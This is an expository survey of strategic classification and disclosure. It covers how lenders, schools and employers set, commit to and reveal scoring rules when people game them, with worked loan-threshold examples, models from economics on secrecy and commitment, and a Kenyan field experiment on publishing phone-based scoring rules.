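# How much a classifier designer should reveal to people who may game it

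## The game between a classifier designer and the people it classifies

A lender decides who gets a loan by applying a rule to facts about each applicant, such as income, debts and the number of open accounts. Applicants want to be approved and can change some of these facts. An applicant who knows or guesses what the rule rewards may open another credit card before applying, and the lender then sees altered data. Strategic classification is the study of how to choose such a rule when people will respond by changing the facts it uses. The same problem arises in hiring, school admissions, welfare eligibility and spam filtering.

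The lender can publish its rule, hide it, or tell applicants something true but incomplete about it, and applicants will behave differently in each case. Models of this choice start from the same basic game and change different parts of it.

### The order of moves

The basic model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it and responds. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, applied it to spam filtering. An email provider commits to a filter, and spammers learn what it is and rewrite their messages, which takes some effort. The provider solves the game backwards by working out the spammers' best response to each possible filter, then installing the filter that does best against the response to it.

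*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) set out the version of the game that later work builds on. Its followers need not be the leader's enemies, since a good college and a good student both gain when the college admits the student. With the lender as designer and the applicants as users, the game runs as follows.

1. The designer publishes a classifier h, a function from a person's features to accept or reject. It knows the manipulation cost c(x, x′), which is what a user pays to move from features x to features x′.
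2. Each user makes a best response, moving to the x′ that gives the largest value of outcome minus cost. A user whom h already accepts stays put, and nobody pays more than acceptance is worth.
3. The designer applies h to the new features. Its payoff is strategic accuracy, the share of users whom it classifies correctly after they have responded.

"Correctly" refers to the features people started with. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a finding that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents would soon buy books just to get their children in. The school would want to judge each child by the number of books the household had before those purchases.

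Step 2 assumes, as most of the literature does, that users are good at calculating their best response. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) keeps the leader and the follower but models the follower with prospect theory, in which people weigh gains, losses and probabilities unevenly.

### A threshold on a line

The game is easiest to see with a single score, as in the model of exams and hiring tests in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024). Applicants at or above some score f are qualified, and those below it are not. An applicant gains 1 from being accepted and loses an amount equal to the distance they move their score.

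If the lender publishes f itself as the threshold, every unqualified applicant less than 1 below f climbs up to it and gets the loan. Suppose it publishes f + 1 instead. An applicant now climbs only if the gap to f + 1 is smaller than 1, which means only if she started above f. Unqualified applicants would have to pay more than the loan is worth to them, so they stay where they are, and the lender classifies everyone correctly. (An applicant at exactly f is indifferent. Cohen and colleagues have indifferent users stay put, so the lender wrongly rejects her, which matters only if many people share that exact score.)

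The cost of this falls on qualified people, since anyone who scores between f and f + 1 deserves the loan but must still pay to get it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average, over all qualified users, of the least each would have to spend to be accepted, whether or not she would choose to spend it. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 4 and f = 2, the social burden is calculated as follows.

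| Published threshold | Starting scores accepted | Strategic accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 1 | 75% | 0 |
| 2.5 | above 1.5 | 87.5% | 0.06 |
| 3 (= f + 1) | above 2 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 3.5 | above 2.5 | 87.5% | 0.56 |

As the threshold rises, accuracy increases to a peak and then falls, while burden only increases. Milli and colleagues proved that this pattern holds whenever features that signal a better outcome are harder to reach and moving to worse ones takes no effort. A higher threshold is never easier for anyone to reach, so any accuracy the designer gains over the rule it would use if nobody changed their features comes with extra burden. The Stackelberg threshold is the highest one worth using, and it has the most accuracy and the most burden in the worthwhile range. A designer that cares about both would choose a lower one.

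The burden can also fall unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Assuming a fixed cost per point of score, they found that the difference in burden between the two groups kept growing as the lending threshold rose. The scores are real but the cost of raising them is assumed, so the result supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

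### Units, and how far the example generalises

The 1 in f + 1 comes from counting rejection as 0 and acceptance as 1, as Cohen and colleagues and Milli and colleagues do. Hardt and colleagues count them as −1 and +1, as do *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) and *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026). Going from −1 to +1 is a gain of 2, so users in those papers will move at any cost below 2. (Hikri and Rosenfeld also multiply the cost by a factor α, which makes the reach 2/α.) With payoffs of −1 and +1, the perfect threshold in the example would be f + 2, and a lender that kept to f + 1 would accept everyone who started above f − 1. A threshold or distance from one paper may therefore need converting before it is used with another.

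Real applicants have many features, and the difficulty of the designer's problem then depends on the cost function. Hardt and colleagues solved the problem for separable costs, c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}. For example, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Whatever region the designer accepts, users who move will choose the point in it with the lowest cost, so the designer loses nothing by considering only rules that accept when c₂ reaches some threshold. This reduces the problem to a search along a line, as in the loan example. The algorithm tries each relevant threshold on a labelled sample, allows for the distance users will move, and keeps the threshold with the fewest errors.

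For general costs, however, getting very close to the best achievable accuracy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method exists unless P = NP. This is true even when the cost is an ordinary distance and the designer knows everyone's true label. Hardt and colleagues also tested their algorithm on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with a cost function they made up to reflect a spammer's lost revenue. It beat a standard classifier once there was even a little gaming, including when they had misjudged the costs.

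### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means changing one's features to be accepted without becoming more qualified. An applicant who goes from 2.3 to 3 in the example is gaming, because she is no more likely to repay than before. The term covers a qualified applicant who changes her features to clear a raised threshold as well as an unqualified one who does so to clear a low threshold. Improvement is change that does make a person more qualified. The basic game excludes improvement because it fixes each user's true label before anyone moves.

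*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) formally distinguishes improvement from gaming. In its example, a software company favours job applicants with open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule improve. If good engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions change the prediction but not the applicants' skill. The company's data could look the same in both cases. The paper therefore measures a rule by how much the average true label changes after people respond to it. If the average rises, the rule encourages improvement, and the paper classes any other result as gaming.

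Knowing which features a rule uses is not enough to tell whether people will respond by gaming it or by improving. Miller and colleagues construct a case where the classifier looks only at a symptom of skill, yet users still improve, because changing the symptom together with a cause of skill is easier than changing the symptom alone. They also prove that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as causal discovery, since anyone with a general method for designing such rules could use it to discover which features cause which.

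Where the features cause the outcome being predicted, telling people the rule may help them improve. Cohen and colleagues, Ghalme and colleagues, and Hikri and Rosenfeld all fix the true labels in advance, so their results about what to reveal apply to settings where people respond by gaming.

### Whether users know the rule

The basic game assumes that users see the exact classifier, even though designers often hide their rules to prevent gaming. Hardt and colleagues argued that secrecy "is not a robust solution to the problem", because information gets out, outsiders can work out a rule by watching whom it accepts, and regulation sometimes requires openness. A leak does no harm if the rule already performs well when everyone knows it. They allowed that in some cases the analysis might show secrecy to be necessary. Brückner and Scheffer had a similar worry about spammers, who can probe a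 filter by sending it test messages.

The assumption is also convenient. A designer that knows what users know can calculate what they will do.

The assumption of full information often does not hold in practice. In *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012) called it "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality", since neither email providers nor credit card companies publish full accounts of their defences. Cohen and colleagues point to the credit-scoring formulas of FICO, Experian and Equifax, which are trade secrets, and to models too complicated for an applicant to understand even when given the details.

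People can still learn something about a hidden formula, though. Ghalme and colleagues mention the mass of online advice on raising a US credit score, and a German campaign that collected volunteers' data to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. Applicants in such cases get some of the rule wrong, so they respond to a slightly different one. The basic game assumes that users know the exact rule. The leak argument of Hardt and colleagues doesn't establish that, though it does show that a designer shouldn't count on ignorance.

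### Rule, commitment and disclosure

"Publishing a classifier" combines three decisions that a designer can make separately: which rule to use, whether to commit to it, and what to reveal about it. For example, a lender could commit to a rule by depositing it with an auditor and giving up the power to change it, while telling applicants nothing. It could also post its current rule on its website and replace it next month.

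In the game of Hardt and colleagues, the designer chooses only the rule and is assumed to commit to it and disclose it fully. In that of Cohen and colleagues, the designer has already committed to a rule and chooses only what to release about it, for instance a set of possible rules that contains the real one. Ghalme and colleagues consider a designer who trained a rule as if everyone would see it. They define the price of opacity as the difference between the rule's error when it is hidden and its error when it is published. Hikri and Rosenfeld have the designer choose the rule and the disclosure together, and remark that it remains unclear whether and why a system would commit to full disclosure.

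Commitment has a value of its own. Without it, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, a lender might refit its rule every year to the data applicants now produce, until refitting gives back the same rule. Applicants in such an equilibrium still respond to the true rule, because they have worked out what it must be. This game therefore differs from the Stackelberg game in whether the designer can commit to a rule, not in whether the rule is secret.

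In the loan example, if the published threshold is 2.2, everyone who started between 1.2 and 2.2 bunches at 2.2, and four in five of them will default. A lender who sees that data raises the threshold. At 2.5, half of the people in the bunch will repay, so the lender gains nothing by changing the threshold. Between 2.5 and 3, most of them will repay, so the lender leaves it alone. Above 3, the lender is turning away qualified people who can't quite reach the threshold, and it would want to let them in. The Nash equilibria therefore run from 2.5 to 3. Milli and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the Nash equilibria always form an interval with the Stackelberg threshold at the top, and they count the lower burden at the other thresholds in the interval as an advantage of Nash equilibria.

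Here commitment only lets the lender pick the most accurate equilibrium. In general, a leader that can commit to a move, or if necessary to a probability distribution over moves, does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits this result to von Stengel and Zamir.

The designer can do strictly better when users differ in how good they are at gaming. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a designer that sets an amount, such as an interest rate, and wants it to match a user's trait η. The designer observes x = η + mβγ, where β is how strongly the rule responds to x, γ is the user's gaming ability and m is how easy the data are to manipulate. Users game more when the rule is more responsive, which makes x less informative about η because the designer can't tell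 a high η from a high γ. If η and γ are uncorrelated with variance 1, and m = 1, the designer's expected squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the error from underusing the data, and the second is the error from gaming.

That error is smallest near β = 0.59, at about 0.29. But if the designer sets β to 0.59 and runs a regression on the resulting data, it gets a slope of 0.74 and is tempted to raise β to match. Users then game more, and repeated refitting settles at 0.68, with an error of about 0.32. (Frankel and Kartik illustrate the same pattern with corresponding values of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.7.) To keep the lower error, the designer has to stay at 0.59 even though it can see that the data deserve more weight. If instead users with more of the trait always find it easier to raise x, an equilibrium exists that sorts everyone perfectly, and commitment doesn't improve accuracy.

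A bank with many competitors may not be able to commit to giving credit scores less weight than the data support, because doing so alone would put it at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to produce the refitted rule, and think a government might have to bring about the committed one.

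## Secrecy and commitment in the economics of incentives

In Frankel and Kartik's model, the designer publishes its rule and benefits from committing to it. Economists have also asked whether an authority does better by keeping secret what it will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared an exam to a police patrol. Teachers who know what an exam covers may teach only that, just as drivers who know where the police are may slow down only there.

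### Hidden and announced patrols

Suppose the police can patrol 2 miles of a 10-mile road. A driver who speeds on a patrolled mile pays a fine of 100, and drivers know how many miles are patrolled. If the police keep the locations secret, each mile has a 1 in 5 chance of being patrolled, so the expected fine for speeding on it is 20. If they announce the locations, the fine for speeding is 100 on two of the miles and zero on the other eight.

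If speeding is worth 15 a mile to a driver and the average fine is 20 a mile, keeping the patrol locations secret deters her on all 10 miles, while announcing them deters her only on the 2 patrolled miles. If speeding is worth 30 a mile, secrecy doesn't deter her at all, because she gains 300 by speeding the whole way and pays 200 in fines. Announcement still deters her on the 2 patrolled miles.

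In general, suppose the police patrol a share q of the road and charge a fine F, and speeding is worth v a mile to drivers. Keeping the patrol locations secret deters speeding everywhere if v < qF and nowhere if v > qF. Announcing them deters speeding only on the patrolled share, and only if v < F. So secrecy is better when v < qF, announcement is better when qF < v < F, and neither has any effect when v > F.

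Drivers on a real road differ. If G(v) is the share of drivers for whom speeding is worth less than v, secrecy prevents a share G(qF) of all possible speeding, and announcement prevents qG(F). With equal numbers of the two drivers above, secrecy prevents 50% and announcement 20%, so the police should keep the locations secret. They should announce them only if speeding is worth 15 a mile to fewer than a fifth of drivers.

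The police can also reveal only part of their plan. If speeding is worth 30 to everyone, they can put both patrols on one 6-mile stretch and announce the stretch but not the exact miles. The average fine there is 33 a mile, which deters speeding on all 6 miles, compared with 2 miles under full announcement and none under full secrecy. The theory of Bayesian persuasion deals with this kind of partial disclosure. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) reaches a related conclusion, that the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime can include random spells of unusually heavy surveillance.

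The same reasoning applies to exams, with topics in place of miles and skipping a topic in place of speeding. Lazear concluded that a school should announce exactly what a test will cover to students who find learning hard, because they will study only if the incentive is concentrated on the tested topics. Students who learn easily are like the 15-a-mile driver, and will study the whole subject if they don't know which topics will be tested. This argument assumes that the exam covers only part of the subject, since a school that could test everything without extra time or expense would have no reason to keep the topics secret.

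### Random weights and balanced effort

Secrecy can be useful even when the designer measures everything it cares about, as Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) showed in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study a whole subject if they could not know which part the exam would cover. They also cite a modern example, the *U.S. News* ranking of law schools, which uses a published formula. Schools have responded by cutting the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and by creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

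In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks. Half of workers find task 1 easier and half find task 2 easier, and only the worker knows which. Effort on the harder task is λ times as burdensome. The employer sees a noisy measure of performance on each task and pays a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of measured performance on each. It wants balance, so it values the smaller of the two efforts δ times as much as the larger. Both tasks are useful to the employer, and "gaming" here means putting too much effort into the easier one.

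Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of published linear contracts can get balanced effort from both kinds of worker. A worker will do both tasks only if the one they find harder pays exactly λ times as much, so the employer would have to offer two contracts. The first would pay more for task 2 and be meant for workers who find task 2 harder, and the second would pay more for task 1 and be meant for workers who find task 1 harder. But the extra pay for task 2 is even more attractive to workers who find task 2 easier, so they would take the first contract and do only task 2. If the employer made the second contract more generous to draw them back, the workers meant for the first contract would want the second one too.

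The employer can instead let a coin toss decide which task pays more, and reveal the result only after the worker has chosen her efforts. One task will pay β per unit and the other kβ, where k is less than 1. A worker who puts everything into task 1 does well if the coin favours task 1 and badly if it doesn't. Spreading her effort insures her against the toss, so a worker who dislikes risk will spread it. The gap between her two efforts is

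ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where r measures her dislike of risk. (This holds when she works on both tasks, which requires k to be below 1/λ.) For example, with λ = 1.2, β = 0.5 and k = 0, a worker with r = 4 puts 0.15 into the easier task and 0.06 into the harder one. With r = 8 the figures are 0.13 and 0.08. A worker who didn't mind risk at all would do only the easier task.

The employer has to pay the worker for bearing this risk, and sometimes that costs more than the balance is worth. If the employer knows which task the worker finds easier, it can get balance by publishing the right rates. If she finds both equally easy, equal rates are enough. The coin toss is also the worse choice if the worker minds risk too little to change what she does, or if the employer's preference for balance is no stronger than the worker's preference between the tasks (δ ≤ λ).

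The coin toss is the better scheme when the employer values balance highly enough and can get it cheaply. Ederer and colleagues prove this for three limiting cases. In the first, workers only slightly prefer one task to the other. In the second, workers strongly dislike risk and the performance measures are precise. In the third, the errors in the two measures are either very small or almost perfectly correlated, so combining the measures does little to reduce risk. In all three, the employer does almost as well as if it knew each worker's preference. Numerical calculations show the same pattern away from the limits.

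All of this assumes that pay is a linear function of measured performance. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if contracts could be arbitrarily complex, some published contract would give the worker the same incentives as the coin toss and cost the employer less. They reply that such a contract would be hard to describe and understand. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the argument for the coin toss rests on simplicity and doesn't apply to an employer that can explain a complicated pay formula.

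They call the coin toss an "opaque" scheme, although the worker knows both pay formulas and the odds. The scheme doesn't require the employer to commit to those odds. If the employer picks the formula at the same time as the worker picks her efforts, the only equilibrium is the same 50–50 lottery. Because the employer can't tell which kind of worker it has, it expects equal output on the two tasks and has no reason to favour either formula.

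### Why a designer should underuse its data

Commitment matters much more in Frankel and Kartik's model, because the designer will want to change its rule once it sees the data. In this model, a user with trait η and gaming ability γ shows the designer x = η + mβγ, where β is how strongly the rule responds to x.

In the earlier example, with m = 1 and with η and γ uncorrelated and of variance 1, the expected squared error was

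L(β) = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

Now suppose the designer keeps refitting its rule to the latest data. The slope in a regression of η on x is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of x, which is 1/(1 + β²). Refitting stops when this slope equals the β that produced the data, so β(1 + β²) = 1, or

β³ = 1 − β.

The designer can reduce the error by choosing a smaller β than the refitted rule uses. The derivative of the error is L′(β) = 4β³ − 2(1 − β). At the refitted rule, 1 − β = β³, so L′ = 2β³, which is positive. Since L is convex, its only minimum is at a smaller β, which satisfies 2β³ = 1 − β.

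The refitted rule makes the best use of the data it is fitted to, but a different rule can beat it because β affects the quality of the data as well as how they are used. Part of the error cannot be removed by any linear use of x, because gaming has blurred x. The rest comes from giving x the wrong weight.

| Rule | β | Error from blurred data | Error from wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
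| Ignores the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best rule with commitment | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Refitted until stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Fitted to data from before any gaming | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

At 0.68 the error from wrong weight is at its minimum of zero, so a small cut in β adds almost nothing to it but immediately reduces the blurring. In this example, a designer who fits a rule to ungamed data and never updates it does no better than one who ignores the data.

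When the trait and gaming ability are correlated, the error may no longer be convex and refitting may have several stopping points. Frankel and Kartik prove that there is still exactly one best rule, and that it responds less to the data than any stopping point with a positive β. If the two are uncorrelated, the correction is modest, because the best β is always more than 79% of the refitted one, however easy the data are to manipulate. The improvement in accuracy can be much larger if the people with the least of the trait are the best at gaming. In the extreme case, the best rule can be almost perfect when the refitted rule is almost useless. Such a correlation is plausible among sellers who pay for fake reviews, since unscrupulous sellers may also cut corners on their products.

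The advice reverses if the designer also wants to know about gaming ability. A college might, if skill at preparing for tests helps students later on. In the example above, once gaming ability gets more than 38% of the weight in what the designer is trying to predict, the designer should respond to the data more strongly than the refitted rule does. The result may also reverse if the designer wants users to raise x for its own sake, as an employer wants output. But if the designer cares about what users spend on gaming, a rule that responds less to the data becomes even more attractive.

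This theory gives the designer a reason to publish β. Users see it before they act, and they game less because it is low. If they couldn't see it, they would respond to the β they expected, and the designer would then want the β that best fit their behavior. If users reason correctly, this leads back to 0.68. A lender that deposited a blunt rule with an auditor and told nobody would be bound by it but would get no reduction in gaming. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, point out that a firm might prefer to publish its algorithm simply because publication lets it move first. They exclude this advantage from their comparison of published and secret algorithms, so that any benefit they find must come from something else.

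### Commitment built into a score or a test

A lender that can't commit to a blunt rule may be able to have someone else make its data less informative. In *Scoring Strategic Agents*, Ball (2025) gives this job to an intermediary, such as a credit bureau. The bureau sees several features of each borrower, combines them into a score and gives the lender only the score. The lender then makes the best decision it can given that score. Borrowers can distort each feature, and only they know how hard this is for them.

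The bureau can change the weights relative to each other, but shrinking them all wouldn't help, because the lender would scale the score back up. The most accurate score gives some features too little weight, which deters borrowers from distorting them, and gives others too much, so that the score is still correct on average. For instance, Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores should give more weight to the length of a person's credit history and less to how much of their credit they are currently using, if the history is harder to manipulate.

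Ball finds that the lender prefers this score to "full disclosure", in which it would see the features themselves. If it saw them, it would use them in the way that looked best at the time, and borrowers would know that. This secrecy keeps data from the lender and doesn't require hiding the scoring rule from borrowers.

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a designer who commits to a test. In one of their examples, a regulator tests car emissions, and manufacturers can install devices that cheat the test. The regulator first publishes the test, which may pass some results only with a certain probability. The manufacturer then secretly decides how much to falsify, and the regulator approves or rejects the car based on the outcome.

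The previous section's loan game is a case of this model if the lender gains s − 2 from a loan to someone whose true score is s. With scores from 0 to 4, the threshold of 3 is an optimal test, because only qualified applicants will raise their scores to reach it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" because it helps the designer, and they prove that an optimal test must induce it.

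The problem gets harder if the scale has a ceiling, as exam marks do. If scores stop at 2.8, no applicant can reach a threshold of 3. With a threshold of 2.8, everyone who starts above 1.8 raises their score to 2.8 and gets a loan, including the unqualified applicants who start between 1.8 and 2.

In this case, the optimal test always approves a score of 2.8 and approves a lower score s with probability 1 − (2.8 − s), which reaches zero at 1.8. An applicant at 1.9 has a 10% chance of approval if she leaves her score unchanged. Raising it to 2.8 would make approval certain but cost her 0.9, so she has nothing to gain. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2.8, about 0.7% of applicants get a loan they shouldn't, compared with 7% under the plain threshold.

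Qualified applicants below 2.8 are also indifferent between staying and climbing, and the solution assumes that they climb. The lender can give them a reason to climb by lowering the approval chances for scores from 2 up to 2.8.

With a ceiling of 2.2, applicants can reach the top score so easily that the lender should approve it only 40% of the time. A higher approval rate would lead too many applicants from far below the standard to raise their scores to the top. If applicants could change their scores without effort or expense, the lender could learn nothing from any test unless it could also detect the changes.

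Perez-Richet and Skreta show that these tests are the best of all tests, including random ones, under two conditions on costs. Raising a score in two steps must cost at least as much as raising it in one. Raising a score from the pass mark to the top must cost either at least as much as faking a very low score or more than approval is worth. The loan example meets both conditions if faking a low score is almost free.

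The designer needs to commit only to the test. The lender doesn't need to be bound to follow the result, because applicants who pass are good enough on average that it wants to approve them, and those who fail are bad enough that it wants to reject them. As with Ball's credit bureau, the designer commits to what information to produce and is then free to decide as it likes.

### Public lotteries and hidden rules

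With a long enough scale, a lender that cares only about correct decisions can use the threshold of 3 and doesn't need lotteries. Lotteries become useful again if the lender also cares about how much applicants spend. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argued in 2019 for random allocations in strategic classification on the grounds that they can improve accuracy and reduce the cost of manipulation.

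The loan example shows how this can happen. Suppose scores run from 0 to 4, and the lender publishes a rule that rejects everyone up to 1.5, accepts everyone from 2.5 up, and in between accepts with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1. Each extra point then raises an applicant's chance of a loan by no more than it costs her, so nobody gains by raising their score. With a slightly gentler slope, anyone who did so would lose. The lender makes some mistakes on scores near 2, but it classifies 93.75% of applicants correctly, and nobody spends anything on raising their score.

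The threshold of 3 classifies everyone correctly, but a quarter of applicants spend an average of 0.5 to reach it, which is 0.125 per applicant across the whole pool. If a correct decision is worth 1, the same as a loan is worth to an applicant, the threshold yields 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 per applicant and the lottery yields 0.9375. The threshold is better if applicants' spending counts for less than half as much as accuracy.

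The lottery needs commitment for the same reason the blunt rule did. Since applicants no longer change their scores, the lender can see exactly who is qualified, and it would like to accept everyone above 2 and nobody below. But if applicants expected it to do that, those just below 2 would start raising their scores again. The lender must therefore keep using the lottery even though it knows who is qualified, and two applicants with the same score will sometimes get different decisions.

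A random rule with public probabilities is different from a fixed rule that is hidden, though applicants may respond to both in the same way. If the lender keeps a fixed threshold secret and applicants think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5, someone with a score of 2.2 sees a 70% chance of acceptance, as in the lottery. Applicants leave their scores unchanged in both cases.

But the lender sets the odds in the lottery, whereas under secrecy the odds are only applicants' guesses about the threshold. If applicants are convinced that the hidden threshold is 2, everyone between 1 and 2 will climb to 2, whatever the threshold really is. If they have no idea of the odds, they might plan for the worst threshold they can imagine. A hidden threshold can also leak, but if the lender draws the lottery after people apply, there is no result to leak beforehand. Lazear's hidden patrols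 and the coin toss of Ederer and colleagues are closer to the lottery in that drivers know how many patrols there are and workers know the odds.

A hidden rule can do better than any lottery as long as applicants stay uncertain. If they keep believing that every threshold from 1.5 to 2.5 is equally likely, the lender can secretly use 2 and classify everyone correctly without burdening them. But applicants who understand what the lender wants will work out that it has chosen 2 and move to that score, which will give the lender a reason to raise the threshold.

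## Experiments on telling people the rule

Hiding a rule helps only if people guess it badly, and publishing it does harm only if people change their behavior to satisfy it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured people's guesses and their changes in behavior in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They revised the paper as *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

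### A phone app in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues built an app called Smart Sensing with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi. It resembled the lending apps from which 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan at the time. Those apps score borrowers by how they use their phones, and some people game them. The researchers retell a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for months, worked out the algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

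The Smart Sensing app ran in the background and recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not what people said in them. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people for resembling a certain kind of person. In the last phase, it offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings (about $10) a week to participants whose phone use suggested a high income, high intelligence or a high level of phone activity. The rule set a payment rather than accepting or rejecting people, starting from a constant and adding or subtracting a certain amount for each call or text, with a floor of 50 shillings.

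Each week the researchers randomly assigned participants a trait and a rule for it, which was either standard or "strategy-robust" and either published or hidden. Participants with a published rule saw the formula in plain words and could move sliders to see what they would earn by behaving differently. One income rule paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received between 6 and 10 pm, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. Participants with a hidden rule learned only which trait the app was meant to detect and how much they could earn. Nobody who had seen the rule for a trait later got a hidden rule for the same trait.

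### Building a rule that expects gaming

The researchers made the standard rule with LASSO, a kind of regression that drops the less useful predictors, and had it keep three. LASSO fits the rule as if people will go on using their phones as before, whereas the robust rule requires an estimate of how much they will change their phone use. The researchers built the robust rule in three steps.

1. They observed ordinary behaviour. In some weeks participants got a flat payment whatever they did, which showed each person's natural level x₀ of each behaviour.
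2. They paid for one behaviour at a time. For example, a participant might get 3 shillings for every text she sent in the evening. The app chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and some rates were negative. The model assumes that changing a behaviour by d costs a person ½cd², so someone who earns β per unit will change it by β/c. The size of the response therefore reveals c.
3. They chose the rule that would do best after people had responded to it. With a single behaviour, this means choosing α and β to minimise the average of

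[y − α − β(x₀ + β/c)]²,

where y is the payment a person should get given their true trait. Ordinary regression minimises the same expression without the β/c. With several behaviours, each has its own β and c.

As in Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming hurts accuracy because some people are better at it than others. If everyone had the same c, the designer could correct for gaming just by lowering the constant α. In Kenya, someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th. The estimator has no measure of each person's gaming ability when it sets the payment, so it averages over the estimated spread of abilities and puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change.

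Here are the two rules for income in the 2020 version, in US cents:

| Behaviour | Cost of changing it (c) | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each call made | 0.591 | +0.625 | +0.542 |
| Each text sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Each text received | 0.038 | +0.065 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received, 6–10 pm | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

At these costs, paying one cent per text would produce about 29 extra texts a week, while paying one cent per call would produce fewer than two extra calls. The robust rule therefore puts almost three quarters less weight on texts sent but barely changes the weight on calls.

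Björkegren and colleagues also ran a simulation to show how badly the usual practice of refitting can go. Refitting settled down in Frankel and Kartik's example, but here it was still alternating between two bad rules after 1,000 rounds. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on ungamed data and about 4,200 once people responded. The robust rule had an error of 6.9. They picked the numbers to make gaming very damaging, so the size of the gap means little.

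Few lenders could spend months paying people to change their behaviour one item at a time. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) try a cheaper method: asking people how they would respond in hypothetical situations. The answers implied that calls were only 1.4 times as hard to change as texts, compared with about 14 times in the experiment. Even so, their model predicts that an income rule based on the survey would have an error of $3.64 when published, close to the $3.59 for a rule based on the experiment and better than the $3.88 for the standard rule. For intelligence, the survey-based rule did no better than the standard one.

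### What disclosure cost

The table shows each rule's typical error in dollars per week, measured as the root mean squared difference between the rule's payments and the correct payments. The figures are from the 2020 version.

| Trait | Standard, hidden | Standard, published | Robust, hidden | Robust, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3.24 | 3.87 | 3.23 | 3.66 |
| Intelligence | 5.15 | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.14 |
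| Phone activity | 3.66 | 5.76 | 2.97 | 4.01 |
| All three | 4.00 | 4.93 | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Publishing the standard rule raised its average error by 23%. But a designer who has to publish can switch to the robust rule, so Björkegren and colleagues measure the cost of transparency by comparing the published robust rule with the hidden standard one. The difference is $0.31, or 8%. They call this an upper bound, because a hidden rule may leak and lose its advantage. Before anyone saw the rules, their model had predicted a cost of $0.15, about half the measured figure.

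These 2020 estimates are imprecise. The $0.31 has a standard error of $0.66, so on those numbers alone publishing might have cost nothing. The estimates in the 2025 version are much more precise. They put the loss from disclosure at 23% for the standard rule (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and 9.3% for the robust one (standard error 4.2 points). The researchers registered the experiment in advance with the AEA RCT Registry. While it was running, but before they analysed the main outcomes, they amended the entry to make squared error the main measure.

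The effect of disclosure also differed greatly between traits, which the averages don't show. Publishing the standard rule raised the error by 58% for phone activity, 19% for income and 3% for intelligence. Disclosure could do little damage to the intelligence rule, which explained less than 1% of the variation in test scores even when nobody was gaming it. The income rule explained about 2%, and the activity rule 62%. Phone activity therefore provides the clearest evidence that disclosure can damage a useful rule, and it is also the easiest trait to fake with a phone.

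Secrecy also protected the rule least when it predicted phone activity. The standard rule's error was $2.40 in weeks without incentives and $3.66 when people had a reason to look active but couldn't see the formula. They probably didn't need to see it, because it is easy to guess that an active phone user makes a lot of calls. It is harder to guess which phone habits indicate income. The income rule rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. Participants who couldn't see it made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts a week, while those who could see it made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the pattern is consistent with people acting on a wrong guess about the hidden rule.

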